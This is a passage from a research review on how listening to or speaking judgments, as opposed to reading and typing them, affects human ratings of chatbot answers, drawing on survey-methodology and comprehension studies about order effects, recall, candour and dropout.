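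A rater comparing two chatbot answers has to remember more than one passage but fewer than five items, and each answer may be much longer than a search snippet. Equal accuracy on single passages may not extend to this task. Asking listeners to score each answer immediately after hearing it would probably reduce how much they have to remember, although neither experiment tested that.

Order may also matter when listeners hear more than two items. *Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search* (Pathiyan Cherumanal, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that people attend most to the first and last spoken results. It describes a planned experiment, but reports no results. In the experiment, 400 people would hear four short passages on a question such as whether zoos should exist, with the order and the proportion of passages for and against varied. Participants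 would give their opinion before and after listening, then try to put a transcript back in the original order. The recency effect in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment was small, but listeners compared only two answers, so there was no middle answer to neglect. Order could have a larger effect when listeners rank four answers.

### What listeners leave out

A summary reveals more about what someone took from a recording than a verdict does. In *Speech vs. Transcript*, Sharma, Shon and colleagues (2024) collected expert summaries of 1,002 two-minute excerpts from radio interviews. Two people summarized each excerpt from the recording, and two others worked from a transcript.

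People who listened to recordings wrote summaries averaging 57 words, while those who read transcripts averaged 79. The listeners' summaries also kept fewer of the names of people, places and organisations in the interview, with an overlap score of 26 out of 100, compared with 34 for the readers' summaries. But two listeners' summaries of the same excerpt resembled each other more than two readers' did. Sharma and colleagues infer that listeners extract the main points, while readers can easily go back to the transcript for details.

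They also conclude that listeners' summaries were more factually consistent with the source than transcript summaries, but the evidence is mixed. An automatic metric scored the listeners' summaries at 84.6 and the transcript summaries at 82.7. But when human judges compared summaries of 30 recordings, they rated the transcript summary more factual in 40% of comparisons and the listener's in 23%, with the rest tied. ChatGPT also favoured the transcript summaries, by 60% to 33%. The human judges and ChatGPT both had the transcript, which may have helped summaries that stayed close to its wording.

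*Beyond Transcripts* (Chaparala, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference in a smaller study, in which 18 people summarised 13 telephone conversations. A language model listed the key facts from all the summaries of a conversation, then checked how many each summary contained. Summaries from audio were about half as long as those from transcripts and contained half as many of the key facts (19% against 38%). The listeners captured less even though they could move back and forth through the recording.

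The researchers compared ten ways of organising the work. When listeners revised their own summaries after reading the transcript, the share of key facts included rose only to 28%. When another person listened to the recording and edited the summary, the share rose to 41%, close to the 44% for summaries written from transcripts and edited the same way. Further rounds of editing made no significant difference. A second team with shorter training did this repeated editing, so the change of team may explain part of the gain.

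A second listener might likewise catch what the first one missed in a chatbot's answer, but this is inferred from evidence about summaries, not ratings. The second rating would also depend on the first, so averaging the two would cancel less error than averaging independent ratings.

### Why speech is harder to check

Readers set their own pace and can reread, whereas listeners have to follow the speaker's pace (*Are working memory and behavioral attention equally important*, a developmental comparison of reading and listening). Listeners have to remember whatever they will need later, and if their attention lapses for a moment, they can miss words that a reader would find again. Replaying the audio helps, but they must first find the right place and then hear it at the speed of speech. In Vtyurina and colleagues' interviews, 16 of the 36 laboratory participants mentioned that they could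 not skim the audio, and 15 mentioned that they had to pay constant attention. One felt that "this is the only chance I'm listening to it".

Readers in Roy and colleagues' experiment saved a lot of time by skimming. They took 22 seconds to go through and judge the longest passages, which averaged 140 words. That is about 380 words a minute, too fast for most people to have read every word. The synthetic voice spoke at about 150 words a minute, and listeners could save time only by stopping early. On average, they judged the longest clips about two-thirds of the way through.

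If control over pace matters this much, readers should lose their advantage when someone else sets the pace. In *Listening Ears or Reading Eyes*, Clinton-Lisell (2021) pooled 46 comprehension studies with 4,687 participants and measured the difference between reading and listening in standard deviations (g), with positive values favouring reading.

| Comparison | Difference (g) | p |
|---|---|---|
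| All studies | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Readers set their own pace | 0.13 | 0.049 |
| Experimenter set the pace | −0.32 | 0.16 |
| Literal questions | −0.01 | 0.93 |
| General comprehension | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Questions that need inference | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The results fit this explanation, although the estimate for when the experimenter sets the pace is too uncertain to show that listening is better. The advantage of self-paced reading is small (g = 0.13), so an average reader would outscore about 55% of listeners. The type of question mattered more. An average reader would outscore about 64% of listeners on questions that need inference, but there was no difference on literal questions.

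The balance between reading and listening may be different for raters who read with difficulty. Setting their own pace helps little if they have to work out each word, and listening removes that work. Reading difficulty may also bias verdicts. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by MacFarlane and colleagues in which people with dyslexia judged fewer written documents irrelevant than other participants did. MacFarlane and colleagues suggest that rejecting a document takes more mental effort for people with dyslexia, whom they associate with low working memory. If so, listening might not help, because it relies on memory too. Education also affects how well people understand spoken information, according to a finding by Leroy and Kauchak that Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues cite.

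Clinton-Lisell (2023), in *Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only?*, found that giving people text and audio together did not reliably improve comprehension over text alone when readers set their own pace (g = 0.06). Struggling readers may benefit, but too few studies have tested them to be sure.

### Errors that a listener is likely to miss

None of these experiments measured how many planted errors listeners and readers caught in a chatbot's answers. Predictions about which errors listeners miss are therefore inferences from the evidence on comprehension and memory.

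Listeners are most likely to miss errors that only show up when someone compares distant parts of an answer. A diet plan might promise 1,500 calories a day and then list meals that add up to 2,100. A listener would have to remember every figure to notice, whereas a reader can go back and check the total. The unfinished wrestling storyline that listeners preferred had this kind of fault. The meta-analysis is consistent with this, since reading helped most with questions that need inference.

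It is less certain that listeners miss more wrong names, dates and quantities than readers do. Listeners' summaries kept fewer names, but a person can notice a detail without writing it down, and the meta-analysis found no difference on literal questions. A listener who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will probably notice the error as readily as a reader if a response says "Sydney". Listeners seem more likely to miss errors in details they would have to look up, because they must first remember them exactly. They can also confuse similar-sounding numbers such as "fifteen" and "fifty".

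Listeners may also miss errors near the end of an answer if they stop early, as many did in Roy and colleagues' experiment. A rating task could require full playback, but that would not guarantee attention. Listeners may not notice invented sources either. One participant in Vtyurina and colleagues' study replied "Was there a URL there?" when asked whether a web address had affected their choice of result.

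Text-to-speech can hide some faults. A misspelled word may sound correct, and a badly laid-out table loses its layout when read aloud. Listeners can't judge spelling or layout, which matters only if the model's users will read its answers.

By contrast, repetition and broken-off sentences bothered people more in audio than in text. Fourteen of Vtyurina and colleagues' laboratory participants complained about truncated sentences in the audio, and others found repeated phrases annoying. Nobody made either complaint about the text version, although the content was the same.

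## Prompts, questions and answer options given aloud

In the rating experiments described so far, the requests began as text and the rating question stayed on the screen. People use "oral prompt" to mean either a request that a user speaks to the model, which can change the model's answer, or a rating question read aloud to the rater, which can change how the rater reports a judgment of that answer.

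### When the user speaks the request

Many voice assistants turn speech into text before passing it to the language model. The text can differ from a typed request because people phrase things differently when they talk, speech recognition gets words wrong, or dictation software rewrites what they said.

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, rewrote test questions to imitate speech or to include typing errors, then compared five models' accuracy on the rewritten and original questions. On average, conversational wording reduced accuracy by 7.4%, wording that resembled a prepared talk by 4.1%, and typing errors by 3.0%. On one set of school arithmetic problems, conversational wording lowered the share of correct answers from 72% to 66%. On multiple-choice questions, speech-like wording and typing errors both reduced accuracy only slightly, and by about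 the same amount.

The loss of accuracy depended mostly on how much of the original wording was kept. Deleting every "um" and "like" from the conversational versions recovered none of the lost accuracy, so hesitations were not the main problem. The most harmful change, which imitated dictation software that condenses a request, reduced accuracy by 24.1%. Part of that loss occurred because condensing changed the meaning of some requests. Among items whose meaning an LLM judge considered unchanged, the loss was 14.9%.

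A language model wrote the "spoken" versions in this experiment, so none of them came from people speaking. The five models were small, and the best current models may do better.

Recordings of real speakers add recognition errors. *Do What I Say* (2026) used recordings of people reading instructions aloud and found that, in some languages and tasks, models followed the typed instruction but struggled with the spoken one. The paper attributes this to the models, not the recordings. However, speech recognition software had a word error rate of 12.7% (about one word in eight) on the same recordings, and 26% on those in Dutch, so unclear audio could explain part of the difference.

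The type of hesitation seems to matter more than the amount. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) covers 13 speakers who interrupted themselves, repeated words or said "um" between 31 and 111 times in five minutes. The most hesitant speaker had a fairly average number of recognition errors, while the second most hesitant, who mainly broke off and repeated words, had the most. In the voice assistant test *VoiceBench* (2024), self-corrections did more harm than other hesitations. A self-correction such as "a table for six, no, seven" leaves both numbers in the transcript. Direct comparisons of the length of real spoken and typed requests are hard to find, so it is unclear whether people ask for more or less when they talk.

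When a question is spoken, the rater and the model may be working from different versions of it. Suppose someone asks aloud whether a dog can eat grapes, and the software transcribes "grapes" as "crepes". The model replies that a small plain one is usually fine. A rater who reads the transcript will find this sensible, but one who hears the recording will find it dangerous, since grapes can poison dogs. Both raters are right about the question they were given. But if the developer stores the listener's low score with the transcript, that score trains the reward model to penalize a sensible answer about crepes. Developers can avoid this by keeping the recording with the transcript and telling raters which one to judge against.

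Spoken requests also complicate comparisons between raters. In some tasks, raters hold their own conversation with the model and then score its answers. A rater who speaks may get a worse answer than one who types, and may correctly give it a lower score, which would look like an effect of speech on judgment. Researchers can rule this out by giving everyone the same stored answers, as Broukhim and colleagues did.

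### Why listeners favour the last option

Raters who settle for an acceptable option instead of looking for the best one, which survey researchers call satisficing, tend to favour early options when they read a question (a primacy effect) and late options when they hear it (a recency effect). Suppose a rater has to choose the main fault of a model's answer from four options: wrong, too long, rude or off topic. Someone reading the list sees "wrong" first, has time to consider it, and may stop there if it seems good enough. A listener has hardly begun to consider "wrong" before hearing "too long", and has no pause for thought until after "off topic", which is then also the option freshest in memory.

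*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) is the largest test of how the order of options affects answers to spoken questions. It covers 548 experiments from telephone surveys that the polling company Gallup ran between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two options, and interviewers read them in one order to half the respondents and in the reverse order to the rest. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points when it was read last instead of first, so an evenly divided public would appear to split about 51 to 49 in favour of the second option. In 19.2% of the experiments, respondents were significantly more likely to choose an option when it was read last (a recency effect), and in 1.8% when it was read first (a primacy effect). The remaining 79% showed no significant effect.

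The average effect was much larger among people who had not gone to college. It also depended on how the interviewer worded the question. Some questions make it clear that options will follow ("Which of the following..."). Others sound complete before the interviewer reads the options, such as "How do you feel about the president? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?"

| Schooling | Average recency effect (points) | Change when the question sounded complete before the options (points) |
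|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 2.89 | −4.45 |
| Finished high school | 2.62 | −2.73 |
| At least some college | 0.57 | No significant change |

These respondents heard every question, so difficulty with reading cannot explain the differences by schooling. Reading a question aloud means a rater with little schooling doesn't have to read it, but it can also make the order of the options affect the rater's answer more. Long sentences and long words increased the recency effect, the tendency to choose the last options heard, among people without college education and made almost no difference among the others. The effect was also larger when the options were full sentences than when they were single words.

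For a spoken rating task, this suggests asking "What was wrong with the answer?", pausing, and then reading out short options. Holbrook and colleagues warn that the smaller order effect may not mean more careful answers. Some people may have started thinking early and accepted the first option that fitted, which would offset other people's tendency to choose later options. Reversing the order of the options for half the raters is a safer remedy because it works whatever the cause.

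Chang and Krosnick (2010), in *Comparing Oral Interviewing with Self-Administered Computerized Questionnaires*, randomly assigned 332 students at Ohio State University to answer questions on a computer or over an intercom with an interviewer. Four of the questions asked for the most important problem in some area and offered four options each. Over the intercom, reversing the order of the options changed the average number of times a student picked from a given pair by 0.49 out of four, or about 12 percentage points per question. On the computer, the change was 0.07, which was not significant.

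Contrary to the usual pattern, the students who read the options showed no primacy effect. Among listeners, the recency effect was clear in students with high college entrance scores but not in those with lower scores, the reverse of what we would expect from the telephone surveys. The evidence for that reversal is weak (p < 0.10), and all the participants were university students, so we can infer little from this result about people with hardly any schooling.

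### A five-point scale read aloud

Research on rating scales mostly finds that people lean towards the end of the scale that comes first, whereas in a spoken list of unrelated options the last one tends to benefit. *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality* (Yan, Cernat and Keusch, 2025) reports this lean in telephone and face-to-face surveys as well as on paper and on screen. A rater who hears "How helpful was the answer? Not at all, slightly, moderately, very or extremely helpful?" may therefore give a lower rating than one who hears the same options in reverse order.

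The likely reason is that a scale has a predictable order. After hearing "not at all, slightly", a listener can guess the rest. The listener may then start at the first point and move along the scale only until an answer seems acceptable, which is called anchoring and adjustment. Yan and Keusch (2015), in *The effects of the direction of rating scales on survey responses*, found evidence for this in a telephone survey where people rated countries on an 11-point scale. Countries with high ratings scored even higher when the scale started from its high end.

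The order of a rating scale can change answers a great deal on a screen. In *Is Satisficing Responsible for Response Order Effects in Rating Scale Questions?*, Keusch and Yan (2018) had 502 members of an Austrian online panel rate brand logos and advertisements on six-point scales. For one logo, 68% of people chose the lower half of the scale for "trustworthy" when the low end came first, compared with 33% when the high end came first. Across all the items, the difference ranged from 14 to 36 percentage points. The scales appeared in large grids, which may have encouraged people to stay near the first column, so a single spoken question may not produce a similar effect.

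Other studies have found that the order of the answer options has no effect. When order does have an effect, answers are more positive if the positive end of the scale comes first, according to Yan and colleagues' review of earlier work in *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings*. They also cite two experiments that found the effect with seven-point scales but not with five-point ones, so a five-point helpfulness scale may be fairly safe from it.

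Even a small effect of answer order would matter, though. The table shows hypothetical results in which one rater in ten moves one step towards the end of the scale that they hear first.

| | Not at all | Slightly | Moderately | Very | Extremely | Average (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 5% | 15% | 30% | 35% | 15% | 3.40 |
| Low end first | 6.5% | 16.5% | 30.5% | 33% | 13.5% | 3.31 |
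| High end first | 4.5% | 14% | 28.5% | 34.5% | 18.5% | 3.49 |

The share of raters who found the answer very or extremely helpful is 46.5% when the scale starts at the low end and 53% when it starts at the high end. If listeners heard the scale from the low end and readers saw it from the high end, a researcher could mistake this difference for an effect of listening. When one rater scores two answers on the same scale, the order affects both scores, so its effect largely cancels out in the comparison. For single scores, reversing the scale for half the raters balances the average, although the order may still bias each rater's own score. If listeners did treat the scale as an ordinary list and favoured the last option, the two lower rows would swap places, and the same precaution would work.

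A choice between two spoken answers needs a different precaution. The question "Was the first answer better, or the second?" always names the second answer last, which could add to the recency effect of hearing that answer last. Varying which answer plays first balances both effects.

### The same questions by text and by voice

A spoken question can affect answers through more than the order of its options. Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015), in *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, studied how carefully and openly people answered. In 2012 they randomly assigned iPhone users to interviews by text message or voice, run by either a person or an automated system. The 634 people who completed the study answered the same 32 questions, with a single letter or a number in text interviews and aloud in voice interviews.

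People who texted their answers rounded numbers less than people who spoke them. On four of the eight questions that asked for a number, the share who gave a figure ending in 0 or 5 was 12 to more than 30 percentage points lower by text. Texters had about half the odds of straightlining (p = 0.047), defined here as choosing the same option for at least six of seven questions on a "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose" scale. They also disclosed more behaviour that others might disapprove of.

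| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of apps on the phone | 50.7 | 42.8 |
| Average number of songs on the phone | 480 | 692 |
| Had ever been a smoker | 46.4% | 36.6% |
| Exercised less than once a week | 25.4% | 12.9% |

*Giving Respondents Voice?* (Revilla, Couper and Ochoa, 2018) mistakenly cites this experiment as evidence that voice gave the better data, which reverses all three findings.

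Schober and colleagues did not check whether the answers were true. They infer that text answers were more accurate because earlier research found that unrounded and more embarrassing answers were more likely to be true. Time pressure is a plausible explanation for the difference between text and voice. About 16 seconds typically passed between messages in text interviews, compared with 4 seconds between turns in voice interviews. People who texted slowly also rounded less than those who texted quickly. Someone texting could open the music app and look up the number of songs, while someone speaking would feel obliged to say something.

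The straightlining result is the most relevant to rating work, because a rater who gives every answer the same score provides no information about which is better. Chang and Krosnick found a similar pattern when students rated politicians. The ratings differed less from one another over the intercom than on the computer, especially among students with lower entrance scores. Both experiments changed how the questions were presented and how the answers were given at the same time, so we can't tell from either whether the loss came from hearing the questions or from speaking the answers. A rater who hears a question and taps a reply might avoid some of the loss.

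Both groups of participants could also read well. Only about 7% of the iPhone users had no education beyond high school. Chang and Krosnick suggest that the advantage of a screen could reverse for people with limited reading skills, because hearing a question might make it easier to understand, but their experiment could not test this.

### A person, a recording or an AI voice

When a live interviewer asks the questions, people tend to give answers they expect the interviewer to approve of. Among the white students in Chang and Krosnick's experiment, 49% of those who spoke to an interviewer said the government should do more to help African Americans, compared with 36% of those who used a computer. The share who said it should do less was 16% with an interviewer and 38% on a computer.

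Schober and colleagues compared human and automated interviewers in both text and speech, so they could separate the effect of the interviewer from the effect of the voice. People disclosed more to the automated systems in both text and speech. Automation did not affect rounding or straightlining, so replacing a human interviewer with a recorded voice may make raters more candid but not more careful.

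A rater might hesitate to tell a friendly interviewer that a chatbot's answer was useless, especially if the interviewer seems to work for the company that made the chatbot. Raters may also be reluctant to admit that they didn't understand an answer. Both are inferences from research on more personal questions, such as how much someone drinks, which are usually more embarrassing to answer.

In audio computer-assisted self-interviewing, a computer plays recorded questions through headphones, and the respondent answers by pressing a key or touching the screen. This can remove the need to read without involving a live interviewer. People nearby cannot hear the question and can learn little about the answer from seeing a keypress. The method should suit raters with little schooling, who might otherwise have to choose between a private form they cannot read and an interviewer they want to please.

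Low-literacy raters would plausibly answer more candidly, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Chang and Krosnick cite earlier studies in which computerised self-interviews worked well even for people who had never used a computer, but people who lack experience with computers do not necessarily lack schooling. The automated voice interviews in Schober and colleagues' experiment also used recorded questions, but respondents had to answer aloud and few of them had little education.

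People who would benefit from audio may be less likely than others to choose it. Lenzner and Höhne (2022), in *Who Is Willing to Use Audio and Voice Inputs in Smartphone Surveys*, asked 2,146 members of a German online panel whether they would let a smartphone read survey questions to them. More than half said yes, and young people and skilled smartphone users were the most willing. But they answered in a written web survey, which people who read poorly are likely to avoid, so the results are a weak guide to what low-literacy raters would want.

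AI voice interviewers combine speech recognition, a language model and text-to-speech, so they can repeat a question, wait while someone finds a quiet room, or ask what an unclear answer meant. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) used such a system to call 104 members of a US survey panel. In the second of two rounds, 70 people picked up, 41 answered at least one question and 30 finished. Among people who started the longer, 123-question version, 57% finished.

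In the first round, when the options included "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal" and a person just said "liberal", the AI recorded "somewhat liberal" without asking. The same problem could easily occur in rating tasks, where a rater who calls an answer "helpful" could end up with a score of "somewhat helpful". Before the second round, the developers changed the system to ask for clarification. Speech recognition errors remained, and Leybzon and colleagues note that they can distort the data if nobody catches them.

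Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, argue that AI interviewers already outperform older automated telephone systems, although transcription errors and uneven follow-up questions still limit them. Both papers have several authors from VKL Research, the company that built the interviewer in the telephone trial. That trial measured completion and satisfaction but did not compare the answers with those obtained by human interviewers.

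It therefore doesn't show whether people are as candid with a conversational AI as with a recording. Most respondents who gave feedback were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human interviewer. But a voice that responds like a person might bring back some of the wish to please, particularly if the rater thinks the AI asking the questions also wrote the answers being rated.

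## Speaking a judgment instead of typing it

A rater can speak a verdict ("the second one"), a score ("seventy") or an explanation ("the first one never tells me how long the rice keeps"). Developers can train a reward model directly on verdicts and scores, and usually collect explanations to check or interpret those judgments. But almost all the research on speaking versus typing answers is about explanations, and its participants mostly gave opinions on politics or public services rather than rating a model's outputs.

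### Verdicts and scores

The closest evidence on spoken judgments comes from consumer research. Klesse, Levav and Goukens (2015), in *The effect of preference modality on self-control*, report six studies of choices between an indulgent option and a more sensible one. People who spoke their choice made more indulgent choices than people who pressed a button, wrote the choice down or took the item, except when they spoke in a foreign language. Klesse and colleagues propose that speaking triggers less self-control than moving a hand.

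A similar effect might appear when a rater compares a flattering chatbot answer with a useful but dull one, although the rater isn't resisting temptation in the same way. The effect might be weaker for raters who work in a second language. No one appears to have tested either possibility on model outputs.

Spoken scores are probably coarser than typed ones, since people in Schober and colleagues' interviews rounded numbers more when they spoke. A rater who would put two answers at 72 and 74 on a slider might say "seventy" for both. Such rounding would turn many slight preferences into ties but have little effect on clear ones.

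### How spoken explanations differ from typed ones

Galasso, Nannicini and Nozza (2024), in *We Need to Talk*, ran three randomised trials with samples that resembled Italy's adult population in gender, age, education and location. In 2023, 1,650 people started a survey about AI, 1,093 a survey about pensions, and 2,006 a survey about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The AI survey asked people what they thought of the spread of AI and its advantages and disadvantages. Participants either typed their answers or recorded them on a phone or computer. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings and a person checked each transcript, so recognition errors should have had little effect on the results.

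Galasso and colleagues excluded empty and meaningless answers and compared the remaining 7,766. Typed answers averaged about 11 words and spoken ones about 25. Spoken answers also repeated words more, with distinct words making up about 91% of a spoken answer and 97% of a typed one. The researchers conclude that people use simpler vocabulary when they speak. Length alone would produce some of the difference in repetition, because longer answers have more chances to repeat a word like "and".

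The researchers had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, score how informative each answer was from 1 to 10. They told it to reward reasons, examples and attention to the complexity of the topic, and to ignore the number of words. Typed answers scored about 3.1 and spoken ones 3.8. In a separate yes-or-no judgment, the model rated 12% of typed answers and 22% of spoken ones as highly informative. But AI judges often give higher scores to longer text, and telling them to ignore length may not prevent this. The researchers controlled for respondents' characteristics, such as age and education, but not for the length of their answers.

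One question allowed a check that relied less on a model's assessment. When asked at what age people should be allowed to retire, participants who spoke their answers were more likely than those who typed to make the age depend on a person's occupation or social position, and less likely to give a single rule for everyone. This difference in content suggests that the extra words were not all padding.

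Other studies found smaller gains. In *Information content in text and voice response formats for open-ended survey questions*, which used a US sample, spoken answers were longer but only slightly more informative, as measured by a statistic called entropy. The method of speaking also matters. *Testing the Use of Voice Input in a Smartphone Web Survey* compared typing with dictation, which shows the words on screen as the person talks, and with voice recording. Dictation produced fewer valid answers and less information than typing, while recording produced longer and more elaborate answers. The type of phone may explain some of the difference, because iPhone users dictated and Android users recorded.

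### What people say when they cannot see their words

Longer spoken answers may express different opinions from typed ones. In *Innovating the collection of open-ended answers*, Gavras, Höhne and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned German smartphone users to type or record answers to six political questions about the country's most important problem, the chancellor and four parties. Of the 2,402 people who finished, 1,477 had typed and 925 had spoken. Spoken answers were significantly longer on every question except the one about the most important problem. For example, typed answers about the Greens averaged 23 words, while spoken answers averaged 39.

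It is unclear whether people use a less diverse vocabulary when they speak. Gavras and colleagues found that distinct words made up about 94% of typed answers and 90% of spoken ones, much as in the Italian trials, but they mistakenly took the lower share to mean that spoken answers had the more diverse vocabulary. A second measure, Yule's K, did show a more diverse vocabulary in spoken answers in their data, but it showed the opposite in the Italian trials. Gavras and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length may have distorted the measures.

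Speakers and typists also raised different topics. Depending on the question, the two groups shared between three and seven of their ten most common topics. Typists tended to mention specific policies and older events, such as the Hartz IV welfare reforms. Speakers were more likely to give broad verdicts ("terrible", "self-absorbed") and to talk through their reasoning. On most questions, speakers individually raised slightly more topics on average than typists, but as a group they covered a narrower range.

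Gavras and colleagues expected spoken answers to be more extreme than typed ones. To measure this, they totalled the positive and negative words in each answer separately, weighting each word by its strength, and took the logarithm of the ratio of the positive total to the negative total. Favourable answers score above zero and unfavourable answers score below it.

| Question | Typed | Spoken | Significant difference |
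|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | −1.23 | −1.78 | Yes |
| Chancellor | 1.69 | 2.11 | No |
| CDU/CSU | 0.02 | 1.01 | Yes |
| SPD | −0.80 | −0.32 | No |
| Greens | 0.66 | 1.47 | Yes |
| AfD | −2.54 | −1.09 | Yes |

Spoken answers were significantly more extreme on three questions and significantly less extreme on one. More importantly for rating work, spoken answers were more favourable on all five questions that asked people to evaluate a politician or a party, and significantly so on three. If raters are also kinder to a chatbot when they speak, their spoken explanations would suggest more satisfaction than typed ones.

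The measure is too sensitive to single words to support that conclusion firmly. An answer with one negative word of weight 0.5 and no positive words scores −6.2, but adding one positive word of weight 0.1 raises the score to −1.6. Longer answers are more likely to contain both kinds of word, which could explain why spoken answers about the far-right AfD looked less hostile. This explanation fits the CDU/CSU and the Greens less well, because their scores moved further from zero in spoken answers.

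### Are spoken views less edited?

Survey researchers often claim that people speak more spontaneously than they type. Gavras and colleagues think that people search their memory for particular facts when they type, but report an overall impression they already hold when they speak. Galasso and colleagues suggest more simply that typing is slow, which leaves time for second thoughts, and that typed words are easy to delete.

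Some of the results fit the idea that people edit spoken answers less than typed ones. In Italy, the share of answers with first-person verbs was about 13 percentage points higher among speakers than among typists, and the share that referred to personal experience was about 3 points higher. The think-aloud remarks in the German recordings also resemble unedited speech. But neither experiment measured how often people revised an answer, and both recording tools let people delete a whole recording and start again.

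Dictation provides a little direct evidence on how often people edit spoken answers. *Expanding Survey Response Options* (Revilla and Couper, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that 42% of iPhone users in the dictation group of the smartphone experiment only dictated their answers, 18% dictated and then corrected the text by hand, and 40% typed. So about three in ten of those who dictated edited the text. A developer who wants first reactions should probably record raters' voices without showing them a transcript.

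The evidence that unedited, spoken answers are more personal is stronger than the evidence that they are more honest. If people tone down typed answers to make them socially acceptable, spoken answers to sensitive questions should be more extreme. Höhne, Gavras and Claassen tested four such questions in Germany in 2021 and found no significant difference in sentiment or extremity between spoken and typed answers, according to Revilla and Couper. Participants in Schober and colleagues' study disclosed more by text than by voice.

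To show that spoken answers are more valid than typed ones, researchers need to compare both with something outside the survey. In work that Gavras and colleagues cite, the sentiment of both spoken and typed answers about parties could predict how people voted. Meitinger, van der Sluis and Schonlau (2024), in *Keep the noise down*, cite the same line of work as evidence that voice can improve this kind of validity. No comparable test appears to exist for ratings of model outputs. Such a test would check whether a rater's spoken or typed judgment better predicts which answer the rater later uses, or which one an expert finds correct.

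Until someone tests whether spontaneous judgments are better, it seems safer to treat them only as different. A quick reaction may be what a developer wants when asking whether a bedtime story is charming, but checking a tax calculation properly includes the second thoughts that typing allows. Personal content is also useful in some ways and not others. "My father can't eat that much salt" is a good explanation for a recipe's low score, but it doesn't show that most people would dislike the recipe.

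### Describing an image and judging an answer

The strongest case for speaking comes from describing images rather than rating outputs. In *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had eight experienced workers describe images in detail for training AI models. In each of two groups of four, two people spoke and two typed descriptions of the same images. The researchers then used a language model to break each description into units, such as a car and its colour.

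| | Spoken | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Units of detail per image | 46.65 | 33.15 |
| Time per image | 117 s | 199 s |
| Units per second | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Speaking produced 13.5 more units per image in 41% less time. Only four people spoke and four typed, so some of the gap could come from differences between the two groups. The count also includes every detail, right or wrong, because Shen and colleagues assume the descriptions are accurate. Still, the difference in speed is large and has an obvious cause, since people talk about three times as fast as they type on a phone, according to earlier research the paper cites.

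Speech suits description because most of the work is producing words, and each correct detail makes the description more useful. In a preference judgment, most of the work is taking in two answers and comparing them, and the rater then makes one choice, which takes about as long to tap as to say. A rater who gives four reasons for preferring answer A has still supplied only one label, and longer reasons don't make that label more likely to be right.

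Speaking would save time when raters must also explain their judgments. In Revilla and Couper's survey, the median time on the first open question was 61 seconds for people who could only type and 27 seconds for the group first asked to record their answers. Broukhim and colleagues' readers took 79 seconds on average to judge a pair of answers. Adding these figures gives about 140 seconds with a typed explanation and 106 with a spoken one, roughly a quarter less. This is only an illustration, because the two tasks were very different.

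Shen and colleagues also compared reading with listening by asking the eight workers questions about earlier descriptions. The workers answered all the questions correctly after reading and 94% after listening, and reading took 15 seconds less. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend that workers read the input and speak the output. That would suit a fluent reader who types slowly, but a rater who cannot read would need to hear the input too.

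### People who will not record their voice

Many people quit surveys that require voice answers. Revilla and Couper's review includes two more German experiments that randomly assigned people to speak or type, one by Lütters and colleagues in 2017 and the 2021 study by Höhne, Gavras and Claassen. The table shows the share of people who started each survey but did not finish it.

| Study | Typing required | Voice required |
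|---|---|---|
| Galasso and colleagues | 2% | 35% |
| Gavras and colleagues | 13% | 45% |
| Höhne, Gavras and Claassen | 24% | 51% |
| Lütters and colleagues | 6% | 51% |

In the German political survey, 45% of the people asked to speak their answers dropped out, even though everyone had agreed beforehand to give both written and spoken answers. Those who stayed skipped 25% to 28% of the voice questions, compared with less than 5% of the typed ones. In the earlier smartphone experiment, 63% of Android users asked to record their voice answered none of the six open questions. Only 3% of iPhone users in the dictation group answered none, the same as among iPhone users who typed. Much of the difficulty may therefore lie with recording, but many iPhone users in the dictation group avoided speaking by typing in the same box.

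These losses complicate every comparison between spoken and typed answers, because people who dislike talking are more likely to drop out when they have to talk, which leaves a more talkative group. In the Italian trials, this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in length. If the 35% who left had stayed and spoken only 11 words each, the average would have fallen from 25 words to about 20, still far above the typed average. Dropout could more easily explain smaller differences, such as the 3-point gap in personal experience.

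Revilla and Couper tested whether offering a text option would keep people in the survey. They randomly divided 1,145 members of a Spanish online panel into four groups and asked them to explain their opinions of nursing homes. One group could only type. A second could choose between typing, dictating and recording. The third was first asked to dictate and the fourth to record, and both saw a text box only if they skipped the question.

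Response rates were lower in all three groups that offered voice, even though everyone could eventually type. They were lowest in the group asked to record, where 15% abandoned the survey at the first question. When people could choose freely, only about 20% of those who answered used their voice. Asking for voice first raised this to around 60% for recording and 80% for dictation, although the dictation figure counts anyone who clicked the button, including people who may then have typed. Answers in the recording group were longer and more repetitive, and on the second question they covered slightly more themes.

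Participants who avoided voice most often cited their surroundings, such as other people in the room, followed by difficulty putting their ideas into spoken words. Better software will not solve either problem. A rater might feel awkward explaining aloud on a bus why a chatbot's advice about contraception was poor, and may never be alone in a crowded home.

Voice can also attract more educated people when a developer wants to reach weak readers. Meitinger and colleagues required voice answers from some of the 2,755 people they studied in a Dutch panel, let the others choose between voice and typing, and got 212 usable recordings. Of these speakers, 55% had a higher education, compared with 37% of people who had the choice and typed. Revilla and Couper found no significant effect of education on the use of voice in Spain, so the Dutch result may not apply elsewhere.

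Like Lenzner and Höhne's respondents, these participants belonged to online panels and were used to written surveys (the Spanish panellists had completed 157 on average). Someone who cannot type an explanation can only speak it, rely on a helper, or give none. Gavras and colleagues suggest that voice answers could reduce the bias that writing skills introduce, but 98% of their participants were native German speakers and none took a reading test.

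### From a recording to a label

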